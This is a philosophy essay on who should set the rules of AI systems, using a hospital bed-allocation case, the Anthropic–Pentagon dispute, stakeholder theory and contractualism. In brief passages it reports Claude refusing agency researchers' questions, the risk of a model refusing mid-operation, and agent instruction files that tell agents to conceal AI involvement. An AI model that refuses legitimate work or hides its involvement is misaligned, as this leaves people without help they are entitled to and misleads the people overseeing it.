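The engineer who is ashamed of the bed rule could ask her manager to move her to another project. She has a good case even if the rule is right, because she claims authority only over her own work. Most people would think badly of a company that threatened to sack her unless she wrote the rule.

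Suppose the developer stays on the project instead of leaving, and secretly adds ten points to the score of whichever patient arrived first. She is now deciding which patients live, in hospitals where nobody knows about the change. Her conscience may trouble her as much as before, but a right to stay out of the project doesn't include a right to control it. *Refusing* means withholding one's own help while leaving others free to go ahead. *Imposing* means using one's control of a system to decide what other people do or receive.

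A refusal can have the same effect as an imposition if nobody else can supply what the refuser withholds. If five companies sell software for allocating beds and one of them won't count age, a hospital that wants to count age can buy from the other four. If only one company sells it, no hospital can buy software that counts age. The same problem arises when doctors refuse to perform abortions. Professional codes often expect them to make sure the patient can find another doctor, which works in a city but does little for a woman in a remote town. The effect of a refusal also depends on its timing, because a hospital has time to look elsewhere if the company announces its limits before the hospital signs a contract, but not if the company switches off the system on a night when the ward is full.

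A company's refusal is also harder to interpret than an engineer's, because only people have consciences, and the people in a company may disagree, as the two engineers do. When a company refuses on grounds of conscience, someone has decided whose conscience it will follow.

### A robot's acts and its makers' acts

The right to refuse assumes that an engineer can do wrong by building a machine that causes harm later. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves consider how robots should act if they can't do wrong themselves. Many people believe in moral *constraints*, which forbid an agent to do certain things even if they would lead to a better outcome. A constraint against killing would explain why most people won't push the stranger off the footbridge to save five others. *Consequentialists* reject such constraints and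 hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

Talbot and colleagues argue that moral constraints apply only to agents, and that robots aren't agents. On this view, a robot that knocks the stranger off the bridge is like a gust of wind that blows him off. Neither can violate a constraint, so we can only compare outcomes, and one death is better than five. They conclude that robots should act as consequentialists would want, even if consequentialism is false for people.

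This would matter in the hospital if a third patient arrived who would gain 20 expected years from the bed, while the younger patient already in it would gain 12. Many doctors would think it wrong to take away treatment the younger patient needs to give it to someone else. But if the system isn't an agent, it breaks no constraint by reassigning the bed, and the outcome is better by eight expected years.

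Even if a machine isn't an agent, the engineers who build it and the staff who carry out its decisions are. A homeowner who rigs a shotgun to his door can't excuse a shooting by saying that the gun isn't an agent. Talbot and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that although a robot should act like a consequentialist, it is sometimes wrong to create one that does.

Whether developers can defend writing a rule that sacrifices one patient for others depends on what moral constraints are for. If constraints exist to stop agents from intending somebody's death, the developers have a fair defence, since they wrote the rule months earlier with no particular patient in mind. If constraints exist to protect people from being sacrificed for others, the patient has the same complaint whether a doctor or a program makes the decision.

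Talbot and colleagues also think that some kinds of uncertainty can permit, or even require, a designer to build a robot that follows a moral view she believes is false. For example, an engineer might be fairly sure that reassigning beds is permissible, but worry that if she is wrong, she will have built something that wrongly kills patients in every hospital that buys it. She could reasonably forbid reassignment, although the patients it would have saved would then die.

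If the constraint binds the designers, their consciences deserve some consideration even though the machine performs the act, but this entitles them only to refuse. An engineer who thinks that reassigning a bed amounts to killing can decline to program that function, and she can campaign for a law against it as any citizen can. She has no authority to secretly disable the function in hospitals that have chosen it.

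### Who the developers are

Even developers who only fill gaps will shape the result, so it matters whether their moral views match other people's. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues compared 175 AI practitioners with a representative sample of 743 people in the United States. On average, the practitioners rated a set of ethical values for AI as less important than the public did and emphasised different ones.

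In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives. Both surveys predate today's systems, and Pew's experts weren't all developers.

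A difference in priorities doesn't show which group is wrong. Practitioners may rate a danger lower because they know how to prevent it, or because they have stopped noticing it. But people who studied at the same universities and work for the same few companies probably share some blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about whom programmers have in mind when they write instructions for AI. It examines the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. These programmers use the agent, but they also do part of a developer's job by setting how it behaves. Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find statements that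 matched Australia's official AI ethics principles, then analysed 702 samples by hand.

Of those samples, 57% mentioned developers, project maintainers or members of the project's community, while only 20% mentioned the software's end users or society. One project, for instance, forbids an agent to submit more than ten proposed changes a day for each person running it, so that human reviewers can keep up. End users appeared mainly in the instructions about fairness, most of which concerned translation or accessibility for disabled people. None of the 93 files analysed for fairness mentioned unfair discrimination. Of 15 files about crediting AI for its work, six had instructions to leave out any sign that an AI had been involved.

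These figures probably exaggerate how little programmers care about outsiders. The files exist to direct work inside a project, so they mostly mention people inside the project. Gao and colleagues also recorded only the parties that a file explicitly mentioned, but a rule that keeps passwords secret protects users without naming them. The researchers didn't test whether agents follow the instructions. Still, the results suggest that programmers left to write their own rules tend to write about the problems they meet at work rather than about outsiders such as hospital patients.

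Developers also have money at stake. The company sells its system to hospital managers, not patients, so it has a reason to choose a rule that managers like. Engineers whose jobs depend on the sale may sincerely come to think that rule fair. Anthropic tries to address this problem in Claude's constitution, which tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when it informs or advises people, though Claude may consider whether its own conduct would harm Anthropic. The instruction is sensible, but Anthropic also trains Claude and has the main say in judging whether Claude follows it.

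The objection from *domination* would apply even if the developers were wise and wanted no money. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, even if that power is never used. A kind master may never beat his slave, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has to keep him in a good mood. In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), Jonne Maas applies this idea to AI, arguing that people who depend on a system are subject to its developers' power, and that this is domination when nobody can hold the developers to account.

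Even if the bed rule is exactly right, the company could change it overnight with a software update, and the patients who depend on it would have no way to object or even find out. Better engineers wouldn't solve this problem. Maas recommends outside audits and ways for people to contest a design. If the company had to publish the rule and get a hospital committee's agreement before changing it, patients would no longer be at the engineers' mercy, even if the engineers' opinions stayed the same.

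### Two companies' rules for their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document comparable to Anthropic's constitution, called the *Model Spec*. OpenAI uses "developers" there to mean customers who build products on its models. Anthropic calls such customers "operators". The hospital group would be such a customer if it built its own bed system on one of these models.

| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) |
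|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | Anthropic's, then business customers', then individual users', though not in a strict order | OpenAI's, then business customers', then individual users' |
| Third parties | They can't give Claude orders, but it should weigh harm to them and treat them considerately | They can't give the model orders, but OpenAI's rules forbid serious harm to them |
| When the model may decline | When a request is seriously unethical, even if it comes from Anthropic | Mainly when OpenAI's own rules forbid the help |

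If the son emailed a hospital's AI assistant to demand the bed for his mother, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would want its model to treat his email as an instruction. Anthropic would rely more on Claude's judgement about how to treat him, while OpenAI relies more on rules that limit what any customer can have the model do. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It also asks Claude to favour conduct that a very wide range of people could accept and to take objectors seriously, which comes close to asking it to weigh onlookers' moral reactions. Both companies have asked members of the public about such rules, but they write the final text themselves.

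Anthropic says Claude may act as a conscientious objector. It wants Claude to refuse in order to avoid taking part, not to steer what other people do, and it tells Claude not to lie, sabotage work or resist retraining to get its way. OpenAI is stricter. It tells its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as enforcing the law or morality, and not to try directly to benefit humanity unless somebody instructs them to. Both companies want their models to be able to refuse without imposing their moral views on others, although models don't always behave as their makers intend.

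It is less clear that the companies hold themselves to the same standard. Each writes top-level rules that ordinary customers cannot change and that apply to a very large number of people. If a customer can easily switch to another company's model, the company is refusing to help. If the customer has built its work around one model, or every company has the same rule, the company comes closer to imposing its moral views.

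### The dispute over military use

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was one such customer. It used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

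These reasons give the company different kinds of authority. Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails, so its warning about weapons deserves weight as expert testimony, although the Department can test the model too. Many researchers would share the objection. Baobao Zhang and colleagues found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work such as logistics.

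Anthropic has no comparable expertise about surveillance. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's whole life. He thinks that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up. He may well be right, but this is a political argument, and an AI engineer is no better placed to settle it than a teacher.

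Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Department of War's request. But he did not try to stop the Department from getting the same thing elsewhere. He accepted that it could choose other contractors and offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he added that operational decisions are the military's job, not any private company's.

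The Department holds that private vendors shouldn't dictate how it uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This argument has some force because the Department's officials answer to an elected president and Anthropic's executives don't. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described much wider limits than Amodei did. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree even about what Anthropic refused. The difference matters because a general can plan around two known exceptions much more easily than around a ban on managing battles.

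The government went far beyond changing suppliers and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

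A buyer can refuse too, and if the Department had only dropped Claude, it would have been doing that. The ban on unrelated business was different because it punished Anthropic for refusing. A right to refuse is worth little if a company can lose its other customers for using it. OpenAI's deal also shows that the Department had another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal didn't decide whether the military would have AI.

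OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper these limits look at least as broad as Anthropic's, so it is doubtful that the limits alone caused the quarrel, though their exact wording and the power to interpret it could matter a great deal. OpenAI describes companies' role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone".

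The courts have disagreed about the government's measures. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, though she wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported.

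On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The main difference, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, is that this law covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary". The majority therefore didn't have to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

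According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence in the Washington case that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations. The Department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation.

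Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the majority thought the way Anthropic trained the model could constrain operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards.

Timing is a real difficulty for conscientious refusal by machines. A company that turns down a contract gives the customer time to find another supplier, but a model that declines an order in the middle of an operation may not. Its makers shaped what it would decline when they trained it months earlier. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a military version might refuse less. A developer can also tell the customer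 in advance what a model will refuse, and let the customer test it before anyone's life depends on it.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

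Neither side has a convincing claim to decide alone what the military may do with AI. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Anthropic may refuse to help exploit the gap, but it can't legislate to close the gap for everybody. If "any lawful use" is the only limit, then where the law doesn't address a kind of surveillance, the officials who want to carry it out also decide whether to do it. Congress could set limits that bind the Department whichever company it buys from, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until then, the people whose movements the government could track have more at stake than either party but no part in the negotiations.

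## The people a decision affects

The patients in the bed case are in much the same position as the people the government could track. The company and the hospital group can agree on a rule without meeting a single patient, though patients will live or die because of it. Having your life at stake seems an excellent reason to have a say. But it is hard to say who counts as affected, and the people with the most at stake would be judging their own case.

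### Stakeholders as a manager sees them

AI ethics borrowed the word "stakeholder" from business schools. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who "can affect, or is affected by" a corporation's pursuit of its goals. His book opens with an invented executive, Bob Collingwood, whose sales are down 15%. Within two weeks he has to deal with a state bill on plant closures, a coalition of consumer groups, a union, and demonstrators angry about air pollution from one of his plants. Collingwood's schedule includes the demonstrators because they organised a protest, but not the people who breathe the same air and stay at home, who are also stakeholders by Freeman's definition.

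*The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* (Freeman, 2004) explains that Freeman and a colleague wrote the definition of a stakeholder from the viewpoint of senior managers. Managers needed a strategy for any group that could affect the firm, or that could respond in kind if the firm affected it. That reasoning doesn't cover the younger patient's baby daughter, who can't respond in kind.

In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished three versions of stakeholder theory. The descriptive version is a model of how companies actually work, in which many groups have interests. The instrumental version is about whether managing those groups well makes companies do better. According to the normative version, every stakeholder's interests have value in themselves. TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory*, an online guide for researchers, presents the normative version as the fundamental one.

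The difference between instrumental and normative reasons matters to people a company can ignore without losing money. If the company loses contracts because families are angry, it has an instrumental reason to consult them, but only while their anger costs it money. The normative reason would remain even if no family ever complained. Freeman says he never had any interest in the distinction, because he thought he was doing descriptive, instrumental and normative work all at once, and that any good theory should. *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* argues that Donaldson and Preston's own normative claim isn't morally substantial. The claim certainly gives little guidance. A hospital that accepts that both patients' interests have value in themselves still doesn't know which of them should get the bed, or whether either should have a say in the rule.

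Two years later, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of which stakeholders managers notice. A group has *power* if it can get the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't, *legitimacy* if people generally regard its claim as proper, and *urgency* if the claim is both pressing and important to the group. The more of these attributes managers think a group has, the more attention they pay it. The company that sells the bed system might fill in the chart like this:

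| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group about to renew its contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals holding the company's servers to ransom | Yes | No | Yes |
| The two patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| The baby daughter | No | Yes | Yes |

The criminals and the dying patients get the same score, which is plausible as a prediction about busy managers. Mitchell, Agle and Wood left the question of whom managers *should* consider to a separate, normative theory. They pointed out that groups without power depend on the power of others. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, the residents and wildlife of Prince William Sound depended on the state government and the courts.

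A developer who charts people's power, urgency and legitimacy makes a mistake by treating the chart as a list of who deserves a say. Power shouldn't count, because people without it are the most likely to need a say. Urgency is a reason to hear a claim soon, but it doesn't make the claim any better. That leaves legitimacy, and the chart includes no criteria for what makes a claim legitimate.

### Everyone affected, or everyone under the rule

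One account, the *all-affected principle* from political philosophy, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything.

Goodin's argument starts from the fact that nobody can tell whom a decision affects until it has an outcome, and the outcome depends on who took part. So the principle has to give a say to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, not only those whom the actual outcome affects. The options also depend on who sets the agenda, so the principle has to include everyone who might be affected by any option that could have come up. A rule that counts years of life is bad for the old, and first come, first served is bad for people who live a long way from the hospital.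 If somebody could have proposed spending the unit's budget on vaccines overseas, then people abroad had their lives at stake too. Goodin was willing to accept something like this conclusion, and thought that smaller groups who decide without outsiders may owe them compensation.

The hospital needn't poll everyone in the world, since people with a lot at stake could have more say than people with hardly anything. But the principle also gives an odd result if everyone affected votes on the night itself, because the patient with more relatives would win. It works better for choosing a rule in advance, when nobody yet knows whether they will be the older patient, the younger one or the son.

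Its rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people subject to a decision's authority, meaning those whom it binds or against whom somebody may enforce it. This explains why French citizens living in France don't vote in British elections, though British policy affects them. In the bed case, both patients are subject to the rule because they can enter the unit only under its terms. The nurse, who has to carry it out, is also subject to it. The son is not obviously subject to it, because it doesn't order him to do anything. The principle seems incomplete if it gives the nurse a say but not the son.

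Perhaps the son is subject to the rule after all, since security guards would stop him if he wheeled his mother into the unit himself. But they would also stop anyone else who tried, so on that reading the principle starts to cover more and more people, as its rival does. Goodin later argued that the principle also extends far beyond national borders, because states claim authority over some of what foreigners do abroad.

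Read narrowly, the all-subjected principle leaves out many of the people machines harm. Neither Baum's driverless car, which learns from its occupants to drive fast, nor its manufacturer has authority over the people who breathe its exhaust. The principle would give those people no say, but they can surely ask somebody to justify what the car does to them. The hospital can also offer a justification to each person separately, which it can't do with control over the rule.

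### What a person could reasonably reject

Thomas Scanlon's *contractualism*, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is a theory of what it takes to justify an act to other people. An act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, you compare the burdens it would place on people in different positions with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. It isn't reasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else more. The reasons for rejecting a principle also have to be ones that anybody in that position would have, so it doesn't matter who is in it or how loudly they complain.

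The older patient could object that counting years of life denies her a 50-point improvement in her chance of survival, and that it will do something similar to any old person who falls ill at the same time as a young one. The younger patient could object that first come, first served denies him a 30-point improvement in his chance of another 40 years on the basis of only two hours in a queue. The theory doesn't measure these complaints, so somebody has to judge which is stronger. Critics have long suspected that the word "reasonably" brings in the moral judgement that the theory was supposed to explain.

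Whoever makes that judgement doesn't have to find out whether the son objects. The rule is wrong if his mother has a decisive complaint against it, and the hospital may use it if nobody has such a complaint, regardless of how families react.

Actual reactions still have some use on this view, because designers are bad at imagining burdens. They may not realize that learning a computer put the value of saving you at five years is itself a burden, or how much relatives suffer in the hours when nobody will say what is happening. People who have been through it can tell the designers. Actual consent matters as well. The older patient may have a strong complaint against a rule that takes the bed from her, but if she gives it up voluntarily, nobody wrongs her by accepting her decision.

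### Fair losses, low expectations and prejudice

Suppose two patients have exactly the same prospects and arrive together, so the hospital tosses a coin for a bed, and the loser is furious. He can't reasonably reject the coin toss, because any method that favoured him would give the other patient the same complaint. So his resentment isn't evidence that the toss was unfair, and the hospital shouldn't toss again because of it. A system that learned from complaints how to allocate beds would gradually favour patients whose families complain most. Still, something terrible has happened to the loser, and his anger isn't a mistake that somebody needs to correct. Explaining the odds to him is only part of his doctor's job.

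People who have learned to accept unfair treatment may not object to it. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were the more deprived group, and had come to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about.

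Old people may also adapt their opinions to the way they are treated. After years of hearing that they are a burden on the health service, some will say that they have had a good innings and the young should go first. If the hospital counts this as approval of its rule, it is using an effect of bad treatment as evidence that the treatment is fair. An opinion that goes against the speaker's interest is normally good evidence, but adaptation is the main exception. The older patient may have adapted or she may be generous, and she would probably use the same words either way. A doctor could ask whether she would want the same for a stranger of 72, and whether she knows that other hospitals treat people of her age differently.

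Suspecting that her answer comes from conditioning is dangerous too, because a designer who can dismiss any answer that way never has to accept one. He should raise the suspicion only when he is using her answer as evidence that the rule is fair. If she turns down the bed, the suspicion gives nobody a reason to override her.

Another patient might object because the bed went to a foreigner. On Scanlon's test this objection has no force, since losing the bed to a foreigner harms him no more than losing it to anyone else would. But real objections usually mix prejudice with other claims. Suppose he says that foreigners always jump the queue, and that he saw this one go in first. The second claim could be true if a clerk entered the wrong arrival time, so the hospital should check it. He also keeps his own claims, however bigoted he is. If the system has underestimated his chance of survival,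 the hospital owes him a correction, as it would anyone else.

### Speaking for those who can't

Contractualism can cover those who are unable to object, because it is about what they could reject. Scanlon suggests imagining a trustee who objects on behalf of a creature that can't weigh reasons. In practice somebody has to act as the trustee, and real trustees have interests and opinions of their own. As with Baum's cows, the trustee's job is to speak for the creature's interests without inventing a moral opinion for it.

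Parents usually speak for infants. They know the child and nearly always love her, but they may also have a personal stake in the decision. If a mother pleads with a hospital on her baby's behalf to save the baby's father, she is also pleading for her own partner, and neither she nor the hospital can easily separate her baby's interests from her own. A court can appoint an independent guardian, who has nothing to gain but may have met the child only once.

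Nobody can get to know future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations. She answers to living people, who appoint and pay her, and future people cannot tell her if she misunderstands them. It is also unclear what she could say for them, because of what Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. If a rule for allocating hospital beds favours the young and so lets more of them survive to have children, those children owe their existence to the rule. It is hard to see how their representative could reject it on their behalf, even if it leaves them with an underfunded hospital.

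Several kinds of people can speak for animals, but none is ideal. A farmer knows when a cow is lame, but he loses money if the milking robot stops so that someone can treat her. A campaigner has no money at stake, but he may want to abolish dairy farming and so may oppose a change that would make this cow's life better. Scientists can measure how heavy a gate a cow will push open to reach fresh grass. That is good evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't settle how much her wants should count against the price of milk.

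To save effort, a developer might ask a language model to answer as a baby, a cow or a citizen of 2090. The answers would be fluent, but they would draw on what living adults have written about babies and cows, and the baby, cow or future citizen could never correct them.

### Being judged by a machine

A patient who had a say in the rule and lost the bed fairly under it might still object that a machine decided. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that she would be right in at least some high-stakes cases, however accurate and unbiased the machine was.

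Susienka's argument rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect everyone is owed simply as a person, unlike the esteem people earn by doing something well. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what the sentence means for that person's life, and should make the judgement her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks a machine can't do it, and that a judge who merely reports a machine's conclusion hasn't done it either. Her argument covers people who already have duties to each other, such as doctors and patients, or fellow citizens. She sets aside autonomous weapons and driverless cars, where people often have no time to take back control. The bed decision resembles both kinds of case, because the consultant has duties to the two patients but can't think about them until the morning.

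Semler also wanted certain decisions to stay with someone who can feel how serious they are. Susienka adds that delegating decisions degrades the people who delegate them. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A consultant who has to refuse one old patient after another may begin to doubt the rule she is applying, but she may never think about it if she only signs forms.

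Susienka says that a machine that applied one standard to everybody would still recognise none of them, even though it would in a sense treat them as equals. She sees no reason to expect AI agents to develop self-reflection or recognition as they become more capable, and even if they did, they would lack the relationships that give a doctor her duties. She expects that if people had to approve each decision as a compromise, they would do so without scrutiny, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning in a Council of Europe report that they may become "moral crumple zones", whose main job is to absorb the blame.

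Susienka's argument is weaker on statistics. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people like her. But when a consultant gives the older patient a 60% chance of survival, that figure also comes from similar people. If using such figures denies people respect, doctors have been denying patients respect for generations. A good doctor also checks whether a patient differs from the others, for instance because somebody gave the patient the wrong drug, and that does seem to be part of taking someone seriously as an individual.

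A right to a human decision can also lead to more deaths, if the machine would have saved more patients than the doctors do. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, despite the loss of recognition, and wants public deliberation to determine when people have a right to a human decision. She would also let people choose an AI judge, as they might after years of prejudice from human judges. That makes sense if recognition is owed to the defendant, who can then waive it. It is harder to reconcile with her claim that delegation also degrades the judge and weakens democratic life, because the defendant can't accept those harms on everyone else's behalf.

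Human decision-makers often fail to give recognition too. A consultant who applies a protocol at three in the morning without looking at the patient hasn't borne any moral weight. So who does the arithmetic may matter less than whether someone with the power to change the result thinks about this patient, accepts the decision as her own and is willing to tell the son so. A hospital could arrange that with or without the machine, but it would have to give the consultant enough time, and it may have bought the machine to save her time.

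### How often developers ask

Developers get plenty of advice to consult the people their systems affect. In *Data Justice in Practice*, a guide for developers, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) say that how much to engage people should depend on a project's context, scale and potential impact. There is less evidence of what developers do in practice. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people on limited questions and rarely gave them real control over the design.

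More recent evidence is less direct. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveys 112 papers about AI agents for socially useful purposes, such as healthcare, disaster response and public administration.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 112 |
|---|---|
| No geographical setting | 82 |
| Any real-world use or small-scale test | 28 |
| Use in the field | 5 |
| A user study as the main evaluation | 11 |
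| A field study as the main evaluation | 5 |

Developers can't consult the people of a place they haven't chosen. The papers on institutions and social policy were the vaguest about place. Only 13% of them named any setting, even counting "global" as one, compared with 37% to 40% of papers on health or the environment. They should have been more specific than the others, because a system that helps to run a court or a benefits office depends heavily on local law.

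However, the survey didn't count consultation, and its labels came from titles and abstracts, where a team that interviewed 50 patients might not have mentioned it. Two language models did much of the labelling. On a sample of 50 papers, chosen partly because the models had disagreed about them, a human coder agreed with each model only 70% of the time about whether anyone had tried the system out. The researchers did check by hand whether each paper named a setting, but their counts of papers naming a specific country, city or population differ (14 in one place, nine in the breakdown by topic). The figures for user studies may also overstate how often developers involved the people affected. If the company tested the bed system on consultants, that would count as a user study even if no patient took part.

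The broad pattern still fits Gao and colleagues' finding that programmers' instructions to coding agents mostly leave out end users and society. Nemkova and colleagues recommend involving affected people before anyone settles the main design choices, and letting them help decide whether a system should exist. In the bed case, the company would have to ask patients before deciding to count years of life. If it asked afterwards, patients might be able to change little more than the wording of the letter to the family.

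## Onlookers and the general public

The newspaper readers abroad will never need a bed in that hospital, and the company's rule won't make their lives better or worse. Some of them are still appalled. They also far outnumber the patients, nurses and engineers, so a system that weighs everybody's moral reactions could end up reflecting mostly theirs.

### A thousand strangers

Suppose a woman's only hope is a kidney from a pig. The transplant is worth 50 units to her, on some scale of how good or bad things are for people. A thousand strangers hear about it and find it distasteful. Each of them minds by 0.1 units, about as much as they would mind an irritating advertisement. If a system adds everything up, it gets

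$$50 - (1{,}000 \times 0.1) = -50,$$

so it refuses her the kidney. Five hundred strangers would have been enough to cancel out her benefit. If the story reached 60 million people, each would have to mind by less than a millionth of a unit.

Under this method, the transplant went from right to wrong within a day because people heard about it, although nothing about the patient or the kidney had changed, so her doctors could have saved her by keeping it secret.

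Small effects on many people sometimes matter a great deal, as when a factory's fumes slightly damage the lungs of everyone in a city. A designer who told the system to ignore reactions as small as 0.1 would therefore need a reason other than their size. If the lung damage should count and the strangers' distaste shouldn't, it must be because distaste is a different kind of thing.

### Preferences about other people's lives

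In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, which are about what the person who holds them does or gets, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people do or get. He thought that equal concern for people requires respecting only their personal preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he thought also counting external preferences would be a kind of double counting.

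In one of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. To use invented numbers, suppose 40 people want to swim and 45 want to see plays, but another ten, who would use neither, vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 50 votes to 45. Dworkin objects that the swimmers win because the vote counts other people's admiration for them as well as their own wish to swim.

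The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice in such a vote. The swimmers and their admirers cast one vote each, and throwing out the admirers' votes would leave ten people uncounted. Hart is right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's worry still applies in the hospital example. If a famous footballer and a stranger have the same prognosis, and the system counts the wishes of everyone who has heard of them, the footballer gets the bed. The stranger can complain that her chance of living depended on how many people liked her, even if each fan was counted only once.

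Excluding external preferences means excluding kind ones too, such as a reader's wish that the baby keep her father. This loses little, because the hospital can count the baby's interest directly, and it should give that interest the same weight no matter how many readers have noticed it.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi argues that ethics should go by people's *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug has an informed preference for the right one. Harsanyi also discards *spurious* preferences, including those that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable, and this would exclude much online outrage.

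In an earlier essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi went further and excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are genuine. On his account, utilitarians try to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't require them to help that person hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his malicious preferences don't count. Nor, on this view, would the misery of a reader who is upset that a foreigner got the bed.

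It doesn't help the woman who needs the kidney, because the strangers bear her no ill will and may be well informed and sincerely believe that mixing human and animal bodies is wrong. Another economist, Ng, would exclude concern for other people's welfare from social evaluation, whether it is kind or malicious. But he means only the part of that concern that goes beyond its effect on a person's own welfare, so if the strangers really feel 0.1 units of discomfort, that discomfort presumably stays in the sum.

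### Hart and Devlin

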